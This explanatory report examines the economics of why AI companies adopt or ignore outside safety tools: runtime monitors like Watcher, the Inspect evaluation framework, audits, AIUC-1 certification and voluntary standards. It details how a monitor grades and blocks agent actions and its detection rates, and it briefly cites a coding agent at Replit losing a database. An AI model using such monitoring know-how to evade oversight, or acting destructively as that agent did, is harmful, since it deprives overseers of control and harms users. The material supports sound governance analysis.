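# Why AI companies adopt or ignore outside safety tools

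## What outside AI safety tools are and what it means to adopt them

Outside AI safety tools are software, tests and certificates that check or limit an AI system and come from an organisation other than the system's developer. Some monitor a system while people use it and block dangerous actions. Some measure a model's capabilities before its release. Others let an independent examiner review how a company manages risk, and a few lead to a certificate the company can show buyers. AI companies can use such tools, build their own equivalents or go without, and few laws influence that choice.

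Suppose a company with sixty employees sells accounting software and is about to release an AI agent, a system that acts through other programs instead of only answering questions. The agent will read customers' invoices, schedule payments and write small scripts. It runs on a model rented from a much larger developer. The company's engineers could write a monitor that checks each payment before it goes out, or the company could buy one. It could also invite outside testers to spend two weeks trying to trick the agent into paying a fake supplier. Or it could release the agent as it is and trust that the model's developer has done enough to make it safe.

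A company whose agent pays customers' invoices can build its own monitor, which keeps the invoices in-house but leaves the people who built the agent to check their own work. Buying a monitor costs money and may show another firm what the customers are doing. Outside testers may find a problem that delays the launch. Doing nothing costs nothing until the agent pays the wrong person, and then part of the loss falls on customers who had no say in the decision. Companies can also combine these options. Apollo Research's *From Research to Product* records that Anthropic built its own monitoring for its coding agent, Claude Code, and then had Apollo Research, an evaluation company, probe it for weaknesses.

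### Four kinds of tool

A runtime monitor watches an AI system in use and flags or blocks some of its actions. Apollo Research sells one called Watcher for coding agents, which write software and run commands on an engineer's computer. Apollo's *Announcing Watcher Live* describes a sequence of checks that get slower and more expensive. Fixed rules immediately settle about 55% of actions, such as reading a file, which is normally allowed. A cheap, fast language model checks the rest and sends any doubtful ones, about 6% of all actions, to a stronger model for a final decision. The models score severity from 1 (entirely benign) to 10 (catastrophic for the organisation), and the customer can choose the score at which blocking starts. In day-to-day use, the monitor blocks fewer than one action in a thousand. Apollo designed it for harm that is immediate and hard to undo, such as sending private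 data to the public internet, rather than for ordinary security flaws in new code, which can wait for a later review.

Apollo reports that the default version caught 92.9% of high-severity actions and blocked no benign ones, while adding 3–5% to the cost of running the agent and 6–8% to the time it takes. Apollo measured detection on its own test set of 1,965 actions, which it made by planting failures in real coding sessions, including some of its own. A bank's traffic might look quite different. The default version also runs on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so "outside" refers to who controls the check, and the checker may still share blind spots with the agent it is checking.

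A monitor like this has to see nearly everything the agent does. According to Apollo Research's *Watcher is now self-serve*, the standard installation hooks into the coding agent and connects to Apollo's cloud, which grades the agent's actions and stores the history. A company that cannot accept this arrangement can host the whole system itself, as described in Apollo Research's *AI Agent Monitoring*. Apollo sells the monitor to companies that run agents, and it offers a basic version for free.

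Software for testing models needs much less access, because the company runs it on its own machines. The best-known current example is Inspect, released in May 2024 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. According to UK AISI's *Inspect*, a test starts with a dataset of questions with target answers or marking guidance. "Solvers" put the questions to the model, perhaps telling it to reason step by step or to criticise its own first answer. A scorer then compares the result with the target, sometimes with the help of another model. Users need a model, or a key for querying someone else's over the internet, and Inspect saves the logs on their own computer by default. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists Inspect as free and open source, so the British government has paid most of the cost of building it and users pay for their own computing.

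UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* reports that Apollo Research dropped its own testing framework after trying Inspect for three months, citing "features which would take us months to build ourselves". It also quotes a staff member at METR, a nonprofit evaluator, who says METR built its own platform on top of Inspect. The institute naturally quotes satisfied users, and both organisations specialise in testing models. Still, the time saving is easy to believe because Inspect comes with a companion collection of more than 200 ready-made tests.

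A company can run all of those tests and keep bad results private. Outside evaluation takes away some of that discretion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "assessment" for any work that measures a system or verifies a claim about it. It reserves "audit" for a systematic, evidence-based examination in which a qualified party reviews an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims, and gives assurance that the information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. The argument for using outsiders rests partly on expertise and partly on incentives, since a developer's own safety team can come under pressure to sign off before a launch date.

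The access outsiders need depends on their task. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier AI developers, describes evaluators who re-run a developer's own tests, evaluators who use their own methods or try to break the safeguards, and specialists who contribute knowledge the developer lacks, for example in biosecurity. Re-running a test may require a nearly identical version of the model and the exact prompts and scoring rules. An open-ended evaluation may call for a version with limited safety training, so that the evaluator can see the model's underlying capabilities. Developers usually grant this access through one-off contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, and Brundage and colleagues point out that the developer can influence the timing, the scope and what gets published. They propose four levels of assurance, place the best current practice at the lowest level, and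 consider the top two not yet feasible.

How to pay for this work is unsettled. According to METR's *Why donate?*, METR relies mainly on donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it uses a significant amount of free access to models; Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in its pilot study of AI agents inside developers. In many other industries the audited company pays its auditor, and Brundage and colleagues call for an urgent search for alternatives.

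Certification gives vendors an examination result they can show to buyers. One current example is AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched in 2025. An accredited auditor reviews the agent's production code, configuration and logs, and the agent is then tested with thousands of hostile prompts, according to Sensiba, an accounting firm provisionally accredited to do these audits. Schellman, the first accredited auditor, says the process usually takes four to eight weeks. The security executive Lenny Zeltser notes that the vendor chooses its own auditor, and in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* compares the scheme's incentives with those of credit ratings, where the rated company pays the agency.

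### Developers and deployers

A deployer builds or runs a product on a model. The accounting company is a deployer that uses somebody else's model. A frontier developer trains the most capable general-purpose models or substantially extends them. Brundage and colleagues count systems as frontier if they are no more than a year behind the state of the art. A company can be both a deployer and a frontier developer, as Anthropic is when it sells Claude Code.

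The accounting company worries about paying the wrong supplier or leaking an invoice. A frontier developer shares those worries, but also worries that criminals may use its model for cyberattacks, that a thief may copy the model, or that a system may do damage inside the company before any customer uses it. Developers also have the researchers and the access to a model's internals that they may need to build their own safeguards. The accounting company can put checks around its rented model but cannot look inside it.

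*The case for AGI safety products*, a personal post by a member of Apollo Research, warns that a firm selling safety tools to the leading AI developers may find that market too small and gradually turn to ordinary business customers. If so, deployers' everyday problems will shape commercial tools more than the developers' rarer and larger ones will. Some tools will likely help with both, since a monitor that stops an agent from leaking a password might also stop a more capable system from doing something worse. But the post treats the extent of this overlap as an open question, and says the whole business case depends on it.

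The value of a deployer's safeguards also depends on the developer. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a deployer would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the underlying model. A sixty-person company has little power to make that second audit happen.

### Formal and working adoption

A company has formally adopted a tool when it has signed the contract, installed the software or received the certificate. Working adoption also requires that the tool run on the systems that matter and that its findings change decisions.

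The American retailer Target had security software but did not act on its warnings in 2013, when thieves stole the details of about 40 million payment cards. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), which draws on press reports, expert analyses and testimony, Target used intrusion-detection software from the company FireEye. The software reportedly raised an urgent alert each time the attackers installed the program that carried the data out. Target's security team did not react and had not allowed the software to delete such programs automatically. Target had also been certified under PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, in September, about two months before the attackers reportedly entered its network.

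Much in that case depended on a setting, and Watcher's customers have a similar choice. They can have the monitor block an action or pass it to the user, and they can raise the score at which it steps in. Staff can also bypass a safeguard entirely. Apollo Research cites a 2025 figure from the security company Snyk that 80% of developers say they bypass their organisation's security policies for AI code. Both companies sell security products, so the figure deserves some caution, but it suggests a gap between having a safeguard and using it, which purchase records would not show.

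Paradox.ai, which makes hiring chatbots, shows how a company can hold a security certificate and still have a serious weakness. It announced in February 2019 that it had passed audits against ISO 27001 and SOC 2, two common information-security standards. In 2025 two researchers guessed the password of an old Paradox test account, "123456", and used it to reach a system for McDonald's job applicants that exposed some 64 million records. When Krebs on Security (2025) asked how the company had passed its audits, Paradox answered that in 2019 it had not held its contractors to the standards it applied internally, and that it had since changed this. The auditors may well have been right about everything they examined. Paradox also said that nobody had logged into the test account since 2019, that its yearly penetration tests had missed the account, and that the researchers viewed only five chats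 containing applicants' information.

The certificate itself can be in doubt. In March 2026 the compliance company Delve responded to an anonymous online post by denying that it issued "fake" SOC 2 reports and saying that only independent licensed auditors give the final opinions. According to TechInformed, Delve had reportedly handled earlier certification work for LiteLLM, a company whose software connects applications to AI models. Dholakia then announced in *LiteLLM + Vanta* that LiteLLM would go through certification again and was looking for independent auditors. Delve disputes the allegations, but a customer who had relied on the earlier certificates would have had trouble judging how far to trust them.

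Working adoption produces other evidence, such as a repaired flaw or a postponed launch. Brundage and colleagues cite pre-release tests in which the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems that developers then fixed. Apollo's switch to Inspect is also working adoption, because Apollo now builds all its new tests in Inspect. Such evidence is much harder to count than certificates, so a published count of "adopters" will usually be a count of formal adopters.

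### What "voluntary" means

A safeguard is voluntary if no law requires it, even though a company may find it very hard to refuse. Apollo's move to Inspect was close to a free choice, since it tried the software and preferred it. Customer demand puts more pressure on a company. Zeltser thinks the clearest reason for a maker of AI agents to seek AIUC-1 would be buyers asking for it, and if the accounting company's largest client asked, the company might decide quickly. Card companies exert even more pressure. They require merchants to comply with PCI DSS before processing card payments, and few large shops could survive on cash alone. This requirement still counts as voluntary here because it comes from the card companies' terms, not from law.

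A law signed on 6 July 2026 made Illinois the first American state to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audits begin on 1 January 2028. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must publish a summary. California and New York have no matching duty, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, which also describes the Illinois audit rules. Most of the law's requirements apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, so they don't cover the accounting company or nearly any other deployer.

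The law requires audits of the large developers, but even they set much of the standard they are audited against. Auditors will check them against safety frameworks that the companies wrote themselves, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026).

A law can also influence companies before it binds them. In September 2026, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveyed state and federal bills, executive actions and industry plans for outside assessment. The same month, CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* that a top OpenAI executive supported compulsory outside reviews. An observer would struggle to tell whether a developer that invites an auditor today believes in audits or is preparing for a legal requirement in 2028.

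### Where the evidence comes from

There is little direct evidence on how AI companies make these choices, partly because the tools are so new. Inspect dates from 2024, AIUC-1 from 2025 and the current version of Watcher from 2026. There are also few frontier developers, so one company's change of mind can shift any average, and their contracts with evaluators are mostly private. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, describes AI systems that are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Even sellers of safety tools are guessing about demand. *The case for AGI safety products* predicts a broad market for monitoring but acknowledges that this has "not yet been verified in practice".

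Older safeguards have a much longer record. Economists have models of when a firm gains from a precaution that partly benefits others. Researchers can count adoptions of voluntary standards and internet security protocols, and can compare what happened before and after changes in liability law, insurance terms and large buyers' rules. In a few experiments, researchers assigned auditors, disclosure or labels at random, which gives the strongest evidence of cause and effect. The evidence on AI companies themselves comes from surveys, public records and a small number of well-documented cases. But the older settings differ from AI in important ways. For example, a frontier developer that agrees to a serious audit probably has to show its trade secrets to an outsider, which a website adopting an encryption protocol does not.

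## What economic theory predicts about a firm's choice

Economists usually assume that a firm takes a precaution when it expects to gain more than it spends. Gains to other people count only if somebody, such as a court, a customer or an insurer, makes them count. For an outside safety tool, that assumption gives a condition with the firm's benefits on the left and its costs on the right. The firm adopts if

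*sH* + *R* + *I* > *P* + *D* + *X* + *K*

*H* is the expected harm the tool prevents in a year. If a data leak would do 100 million of damage and a monitor cuts the yearly chance of one from 15% to 5%, *H* is 10 million. The firm itself bears a share *s* of that harm, through repairs, refunds, lost customers and damages, and the rest is an externality that falls on other people. *R* is the profit on sales the firm would not make without the tool, such as a contract with a bank that buys only from certified vendors. *I* is any saving on insurance or legal claims that *s* does not already include. Insurance makes it easy to count the same money twice, because a firm whose insurer pays for leaks bears less of each leak but may also get a lower premium if it installs a monitor.

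On the cost side, *P* is the price, including staff time. *D* is delay, such as a launch that waits for the testers or an agent that runs more slowly because a monitor checks its work. *X* is the cost of letting an outsider see code, prompts or customers' data. *K* is the legal risk of learning about a fault. A company that tests its agent and finds a weakness has to fix it or explain in court later why it did not, while a company that never tested can plead ignorance. Where judges treat a failure to test as negligence, that plea is weaker, so *K* shrinks and may turn negative because looking for faults protects the firm.

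Suppose a monitor costs a company 4 million a year, including all four costs, and prevents 10 million of expected harm. It doesn't increase sales or lower insurance premiums. If the company bears 20% of the harm, it would spend 4 million to save 2 million, so it declines. If it bears 50%, it saves 5 million, so it adopts the monitor. The break-even share is 40%. In both cases, the monitor works equally well and adopting it would give society a net gain of 6 million.

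The company that bears 20% might install the monitor if a customer offered contracts worth more than 2 million in profit on that condition, or if the seller cut the price by more than half. The effect of stricter liability is harder to predict, because it raises *s* but also raises *K* if courts punish known faults more harshly than unknown ones. The company that bears 50% gains only 1 million by installing the monitor, so another 1.5 million of legal risk would deter it.

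A company can gain sales as soon as it has a certificate to show, but it avoids losses only if it runs the monitor and someone acts on the alarms. A company with a small *s* and a large *R* therefore has good reason to adopt the monitor formally and go no further.

A company can make the same calculation for a monitor it builds itself. *X* falls almost to zero, *P* may rise, and *R* probably shrinks, since buyers have less reason to trust a seller's check on itself. A frontier developer has plenty of engineers and valuable secrets, so it will often choose to build. A small deployer will more often buy a monitor or go without one.

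Some evidence from banking supports the emphasis on who bears the loss, but it complicates the prediction about spending. *The Economics of Information Security*, a 2006 review by Anderson and Moore, compares American and British banks. American banks generally had to refund a disputed card transaction unless they could show that the customer was cheating, while British banks mostly avoided refunds by insisting that their cash machines were secure. The British banks bore a smaller share of the losses, so they should have spent less on security, but they spent more and also suffered more fraud. The review attributes this to carelessness among staff, who knew that nobody would take customers' complaints seriously. A firm that bears little of the harm may therefore still have a large security budget and waste it.

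The other weak point is *H*. A company can estimate how often its agent pays the wrong supplier, because these errors happen often enough to count. Nobody has a comparable record for rare and severe AI accidents, and a manager who has never seen one may enter zero.

### When the benefit depends on other firms

A safety tool may also be worth more to a company when others use it. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) studies products that become more useful as more people use them. The effect can be direct, as when each new telephone subscriber is another person to call, or indirect, as when more computer owners attract more software. Inspect, the British government's free testing software, plausibly works in the indirect way, because every organisation that writes and shares a test in it adds to the tests that others can run. A certificate may too,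 since buyers are more likely to recognise one that many vendors hold.

In Katz and Shapiro's model, a buyer will pay up to *r* + *v*(*y*) for a product, where *r* is its value to that buyer on its own and *v*(*y*) is the value added by a network of expected size *y*. Buyers must guess *y* before they buy, and there can be several outcomes in which their guesses turn out to be right. For example, if buyers expect one seller to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and it will dominate. Katz and Shapiro also found that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility with other products, even where it would benefit society. By the same logic, the seller of a leading AI monitor might prefer a log format that competing tools cannot read.

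A second invented example shows how a useful tool can go unused. Ten firms are considering a shared certificate that costs each of them 4 million. A firm that adopts it gains 1 million, plus 0.5 million for every other firm that adopts.

| Other adopters | Benefit to the firm (million) | Benefit minus cost (million) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | −3.0 |
| 3 | 2.5 | −1.5 |
| 5 | 3.5 | −0.5 |
| 6 | 4.0 | 0 |
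| 7 | 4.5 | +0.5 |
| 9 | 5.5 | +1.5 |

The first firm to get the certificate loses 3 million, so no firm wants to go first. Once all ten firms have it, a firm that drops out saves 4 million but gives up 5.5 million, so they all keep it. Both outcomes are stable, although the ten firms together are 15 million better off when they all have the certificate. The critical mass is six adopters. At that point the next firm breaks even by joining, and once it does, each remaining firm would gain by joining too.

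Anderson and Moore credit Katz and Shapiro with the S-shaped curve, in which adoption is slow until it reaches a critical mass and then speeds up. But Katz and Shapiro's 1985 model covers a single period, so it has no early or late adopters. *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) describes the path more directly. In this model, users can see who has already adopted, and they join once their own benefit exceeds their cost. Often no user would gain by adopting first, even though a group of them would gain by adopting together.

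Ozment and Schechter list six ways to get a technology adopted when it has little value until enough others use it. An authority can require everyone to adopt it, or only enough users to pass the tipping point. The designers can bundle it with something that is useful immediately, or make it valuable inside a single large organisation. A group can agree to adopt it together, or somebody can subsidise the cost.

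These remedies differ a lot in cost. In the ten-firm example, a sponsor who recruits one firm at a time and covers each one's initial shortfall pays 3 million to the first, 2.5 million to the second and so on down to 0.5 million to the sixth, or 10.5 million in all. If the six join on the same day, each is short by only 0.5 million and the sponsor pays 3 million in total. If all ten sign together, they need no subsidy, provided they trust one another to go through with it. Heal and Kunreuther (2007), in *Modeling interdependent risks*, show in a related model that the cheapest way to tip everyone else is through the smallest group able to do so. The certificate's owner could also pay for the early discounts and recover the money from later customers, so solving a bootstrapping problem does not always require a government.

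Adoption depends heavily on how useful a tool is to its first user. Ozment and Schechter point out that companies bought their first fax machines to connect their own offices, so the machines were useful before other companies had them. A monitor that stops a coding agent from deleting a company's files also helps its first user, so it can spread one firm at a time. A certificate can't spread this way because it doesn't help a firm until buyers have heard of it.

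A firm's risk can also depend on other firms' precautions. In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2002) consider two airlines that transfer bags to each other and have no time to screen the transfers. A bomb would cost an airline 1,000. An airline that doesn't screen its own bags has a 20% chance of bringing a bomb aboard in one of them. If its partner doesn't screen, there is another 10% chance that a transferred bag brings one aboard. (These probabilities are far too high for real airlines, to keep the arithmetic simple.) Screening its own bags costs an airline 185.

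Screening bags is worth less to an airline when its partner does not screen. If the partner screens, screening removes an expected loss of 200, which is more than the 185 it costs. If the partner does not, screening is worth only 180, because one time in ten the partner's bag would have destroyed the plane anyway. So either both airlines screen, at a cost of 185 each, or neither does, and each expects to lose 280.

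However, this happens only in a narrow range of costs. With two airlines, both outcomes are stable when screening costs between 180 and 200, and with ten airlines the range is 180.9 to 200. Whatever the others do, each airline screens if the cost is below this range and doesn't if it is above.

Computers on a shared network are much worse off than airlines, because one infected machine can infect all the others, while a bomb explodes only once. If the airline probabilities also apply to computers, protection is still worth 180 to an owner with one unprotected neighbour. Under Kunreuther and Heal's formula, that value falls to about 77 with nine unprotected neighbours and about 1 with forty-nine, so an owner in a very large unprotected network has almost no incentive to invest in protection.

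Vaccination works the other way round. If everybody else has had the vaccine, one more person gains little from it, so some people will skip it and rely on the rest. Both patterns could occur in AI. An agent that takes instructions from other companies' agents resembles a computer on an insecure network. Testing a widely rented model is more like vaccination, because if one customer finds a flaw and the developer repairs it, the other customers benefit without having tested anything. Whether one firm's adoption encourages or discourages the next therefore depends on how harm spreads between firms.

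In theory, if each airline had to pay for the damage its bags do to others, it would screen at any cost below 300. But Kunreuther and Heal note that investigators needed months of forensic work to establish which bag destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988. An AI accident that involves a model developer, a deployer and several connected programs could be just as hard to trace. Kunreuther and Heal also suggest that an industry association could require its members to screen bags and give those members a seal of approval. Members could then refuse bags from all other airlines. That might work for AI agents too, if enough companies refused to connect to unmonitored ones.

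### What buyers cannot see

The extra sales in the inequality depend on buyers being able to recognise a safer product. The economist George Akerlof explained what happens when they can't, and Anderson and Moore retell his argument with numbers. A town has 50 good used cars for sale, worth $2,000 each, and 50 bad ones, or "lemons", worth $1,000 each. Sellers know which is which, but buyers don't. Nobody with a good car will sell for $1,500, the average value, so the good cars disappear from the market and the price drops to about $1,000. This is called adverse selection because the terms on offer attract mainly the worse cars.

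Anderson and Moore argue that the software market has the same problem. Buyers have no reason to trust a vendor's claims about security, so they will not pay extra for it, and vendors have little reason to provide it. Often the vendor does not know how secure its product is either. An AI agent seems, if anything, harder to judge, because a demonstration shows what it can do but rarely reveals a failure that happens once in ten thousand tasks. The argument is weaker where buyers learn from experience or a seller can offer a believable warranty, although buyers learn slowly from experience when failures are rare.

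A good seller may be able to set itself apart by signalling, which means doing something that a bad seller would find too expensive to copy. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a careful vendor can pass a strict audit for 1 million, while a careless one would first have to spend 5 million on repairs. If the certificate brings in 3 million of profit, only the careful vendor will get it, and buyers can infer that a certified vendor is careful. But if some auditor will pass anybody for 1 million, both vendors will buy the certificate and buyers will learn nothing from it. Anderson and Moore warn of such a race to the bottom, in which dubious companies are the most eager to buy certificates and ordinary ones shop around for the easiest deal. They cite measurements of certified websites that fit this pattern. A signal can also sort vendors by size instead of safety, because a large company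 can afford a million-dollar audit more easily than a small one can.

According to another argument, buyers need no certificate because they can treat silence as bad news. Suppose ten vendors have safety scores from 1 to 10, each can prove its score at no cost, and buyers pay in proportion to the score. If no vendor publishes, buyers assume the average, 5.5. The vendor with a 10 then gains by publishing. That lowers the average of the silent vendors to 5, so the vendor with a 9 publishes too, and so on until only the worst vendor is left, with nothing to gain by publishing. A sensible buyer should therefore assume that a vendor who publishes nothing has the lowest score.

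A modest publishing cost is enough to prevent full disclosure. If publishing costs a vendor as much as two points of safety are worth, vendors with scores of 6 and above still publish, but a vendor with a 5 no longer gains by it. The lower half of the market stays silent, and buyers cannot tell a vendor with a 5 from one with a 1. The argument for full disclosure also assumes that buyers notice when a result is missing and know that the vendor has one to hide. Experiments can test whether buyers notice. A vendor that never ran the test has nothing to disclose, and the legal risk of learning about a fault gives it a reason not to run one.

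Safety tools have a lemons problem. A company comparing two monitors can see their prices and how much each slows the agent down, but it will struggle to judge which one would catch a rare disaster. Sellers may therefore compete on the features that buyers can check.

### Racing, auditing and the threat of law

How much a company in a race loses by delaying depends on what its rivals do. *Both eyes open* (Bova 2024) models AI companies competing to bring a new capability to market. Each company can develop it safely, or skip precautions and go faster, at some risk of a disaster that wipes out the gain. In one illustrative setting, skipping precautions makes a company 1.5 times as fast and carries a 60% risk of disaster.

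In that setting, the prize is worth 100 per unit of time and precautions cost 1. Without auditors, and ignoring the small income that companies earn along the way, two careful companies each expect 49. If only one rushes, it expects 60, and the careful one loses the 1 it spends on precautions. If both rush, each expects 30. Rushing pays better whatever the rival does, even though both companies would prefer that neither rushed. A company in this position may turn down an outside test that it would gladly accept if its competitors had to take it too.

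Faster development is also a benefit in Bova's model. When the risk is low and the gain in speed is large, society is better off if companies rush, and strict auditing does harm by slowing them down. The level of risk is an assumption in the model, so the case for auditors depends on how dangerous one thinks the technology is.

Bova mainly asks how a government should pay auditors when it cannot tell good ones from bad ones. In the model, a good auditor catches unsafe companies 60% of the time, while a bad one never does, but the good auditor's costs leave it 1 unit worse off than the bad one. Companies can tell which kind they face, and many will behave well only when the auditor is good.

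Paying auditors a bounty for every unsafe company they catch fails in the long run. Companies that face a good auditor behave safely, so the auditor catches nobody, earns no bounty and is left with a loss of 1. Auditors eventually stop investing in good auditing, and companies become unsafe again. Bova's alternative is to pay every auditor 1.2 and take the money back if it misses an unsafe company. A good auditor whose clients behave safely then earns 0.2, while a bad one loses its payment and earns nothing. Good auditing survives, though not everywhere, because auditors sometimes grow complacent and unsafe behaviour returns for a while.

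Audits are compulsory in this model, so it cannot explain why a company would volunteer for one. It is more relevant to arrangements like the Illinois audits that begin in 2028, though only loosely. The standard version has 50 AI companies, and Bova reports that the benefits of paying auditors weaken when about ten companies dominate the market. The model also requires the government to find out independently when an auditor has missed something, which will be hard if the most important failures are rare. The model still gives a reason to distrust any scheme that judges auditors by the number of faults they find, because a good auditor may find few.

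Companies sometimes regulate themselves because they fear a law. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, start from the fact that campaigning for regulation takes money and effort. Suppose campaigners would gain 10 million from a new law and would have to spend 3 million to get it passed (the figures are invented). They will campaign for it. If the industry voluntarily adopts measures worth 8 million to them, the law would add only 2 million, which is less than the campaign would cost, so they drop it. The campaigners end up with 8 million instead of 7 million, and the companies avoid a stricter rule. The paper sets out conditions under which such self-regulation leaves nobody worse off, once the cost of the political fight is included.

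Maxwell and colleagues also found that American companies cut their releases of toxic chemicals more when membership in conservation groups rose. They treat that membership as a measure of the threat of regulation, but it is an imperfect one because people who join conservation groups may also boycott polluters or sue them. Innes and Sam (2008) list both risks among the other reasons for voluntary restraint. They also list the possibility that a company restrains itself to encourage a stricter standard, rather than to prevent one, because the standard will cost its rivals more. The OpenAI executive who backed compulsory outside reviews in September 2026 could have had that motive or could simply have thought the reviews a good idea, and public support alone does not show which.

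Like other shared benefits, preventing a law invites free riding, because every developer gains, including those that did nothing to help. A handful of frontier developers with an industry body can probably overcome this problem better than thousands of deployers can. These developers may also prefer measures that legislators can see, such as published policies and signed commitments, over an effective monitor that nobody outside the company hears about.

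### Whether safety tools can be a business

In *The case for AGI safety products*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research argues that some tools can both make artificial general intelligence (AGI) safer and earn a profit. He uses AGI to mean systems that can automate AI safety research, for instance by running a project that would take a human expert at least six months. His candidates include tools for evaluation, monitoring, computer security, automated attack testing and studying models' internal workings. Apollo sells one of these products, so he has a commercial interest in the argument.

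He observes that customers have begun to meet small versions of the failures that safety researchers worry about, such as an incident in which a database was lost at Replit, a company that makes a coding agent. A business that wants to prevent such accidents might pay for a tool that also helps against worse ones. He expects a large market if AI takes over much of the economy. He notes that IT security is about 5–10% of the size of the IT market, but accepts that the share for AI safety could be much lower or higher. Paying customers would also provide data on real failures, and investors might fund expensive automated research faster than donors do. He thinks that if people who care about extreme risks stay out of this market, companies that care only about profit will enter it too late, after the failures have begun.

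The inequality helps show where this could work. Suppose a disaster would cost 100 billion and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in a given year, so the expected harm is 10 million a year. A company worth 2 billion can't lose more than that, so it bears at most 2% of the harm, or 0.2 million a year. It would not pay 4 million for a monitor that prevented only this disaster. But if the monitor also prevented 6 million of everyday losses, of which the company bears 80%, the company would save another 4.8 million. Its total benefit would be up to 5 million, so it would buy the monitor, and society would be protected against the disaster almost as a by-product. Hobbhahn's case depends on the same monitor preventing both kinds of loss.

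With the same numbers, customers can prefer a monitor that prevents less total harm, even if nobody is careless or dishonest. Suppose the seller can redesign the monitor so that it prevents 10% more of the everyday losses but no longer catches the disaster. The redesigned version is worth 5.28 million to the customer instead of 5 million, so customers prefer it, but the total harm prevented drops from 16 million to 6.6 million.

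Hobbhahn calls this danger "getting pulled sideways" and gives examples from his own industry. AI developers that buy safety tests may also want capability tests and training environments, which are more profitable. A safety monitor can also be sold as a tool for analysing a model's capabilities. He also worries about motivated reasoning, because a founder can defend almost any detour by saying it will help the company grow and pay for more safety work later. One reader commented on the post that successful start-ups usually change direction at least once, and that a company with money and a large team can return to the harder problem. That may be true, but it is very close to the reasoning Hobbhahn says he distrusts in himself.

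His argument also depends on today's monitors and tests remaining useful for later systems. He expects this because the first systems able to automate AI research will, in his view, be scaled-up descendants of current ones. He says the argument should not convince anyone who thinks safety depends mainly on theoretical breakthroughs. He would leave most theoretical and governance work to non-profits or governments, because there is no product to sell.

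The price of a tool also depends on how many customers share its development cost. If a specialised tool costs 20 million a year to develop, five frontier developers would have to pay 4 million each, while a thousand deployers would pay 20,000 each. Frontier developers are also the firms best able to build their own tools, and they have the most to lose by showing their systems to outsiders. So the commercial market will probably grow first among deployers.

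### Predictions

Some of these arguments pull in different directions, but together they give several predictions that evidence could support or refute.

- Adoption should rise when a rule or contract moves more of the loss onto the firm, and should rise less at firms too poor to pay for the damage they cause. If firms respond by testing less, the legal risk of learning about faults is probably the stronger force.
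- Tools that are useful to a single firm from the first day should spread gradually. Certificates and shared protocols should stay rare until a large buyer, an industry body or a subsidy gets them past a critical mass. Steady growth of a certificate without any such push would count against this.
- Where vendors choose their own auditor and a pass is cheap, certified products should be no safer than uncertified ones, and might be worse.
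- Many firms with mediocre results should stay silent even when disclosure is fairly cheap, and buyers should penalise them less than the theory of silence as bad news implies they ought to.
- Voluntary commitments should multiply when a law looks likely and weaken when the threat recedes.
- Frontier developers should build most of their own monitoring and bring in outsiders for expertise or credibility that they lack. Sellers of safety tools should earn most of their money from deployers.

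## What the records of voluntary standards and certificates show

Companies have sought voluntary certificates in large numbers for decades, so researchers can check some of these predictions against what companies did. The fullest records concern management standards, which list practices that a company should follow, such as setting objectives, training staff and auditing itself. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the best-known ones: ISO 9000 for quality, ISO 14001 for the environment and, with a sister body, ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. To get a certificate, a company must show an outside auditor that it follows the practices, but it does not have to reach any particular result. A factory can hold an ISO 14001 certificate and still pollute heavily, as long as it has a system for managing its pollution.

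### How certificates spread

At the end of 2003, more than 560,000 sites in 152 countries held ISO 9000 certificates. A common explanation was that European firms adopted the standard first and then demanded it from their suppliers, including foreign ones, and that other firms in the suppliers' countries followed. In *Global Diffusion of ISO 9000 Certification Through Supply Chains*, Corbett (2006) used a survey of more than 5,000 firms in nine countries to test four conditions that must hold if this explanation is true. The results were consistent with it for part of the standard's spread. They can't rule out that exporters would have certified anyway, perhaps because they were better run. Still, the results roughly match the critical-mass argument, which predicts that large buyers recruit the first adopters in each country and other firms join later.

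A distant buyer has more use for a certificate than a nearby one, who can visit the factory or ask around. King, Lenox and Terlaak (2005), in *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions*, tested this idea on 7,899 American factories from 1995 to 2001. They had no data on who bought from whom, so they guessed the likely buyers from industry statistics and measured how far each factory was from the nearest plant in the industry that bought most of its kind of product. Factories farther from these likely buyers were more likely to get an ISO 14001 certificate. So were factories in export-heavy industries, though that result was weaker. Delmas and Toffel (2008) also observe that firms often adopt ISO 14001 because customers ask for it or soon might.

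King and colleagues also looked at whether each factory had a working system for managing its environmental effects. American factories tell the government what prompted the changes they make to reduce waste. The researchers counted a factory as having a working system if it credited a source such as an internal audit or a formal employee suggestion scheme. Ford, GM and Toyota had announced that they would favour certified facilities, and the carmakers' suppliers were more likely than other factories to certify. But the researchers found no evidence that these suppliers were more likely to have a working system. Factories that shared an owner with a likely buyer were more likely to certify and less likely to have a working system. Pressure from buyers seems to have led to certification more reliably than to working systems.

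The certificates still had some value as evidence, because certified factories as a whole were more likely than others to have a working environmental management system. Many organisations had such a system before ISO 14001 existed, and the certificate let them prove it to buyers who could not see it for themselves. The measure also misses factories whose systems needed no further changes.

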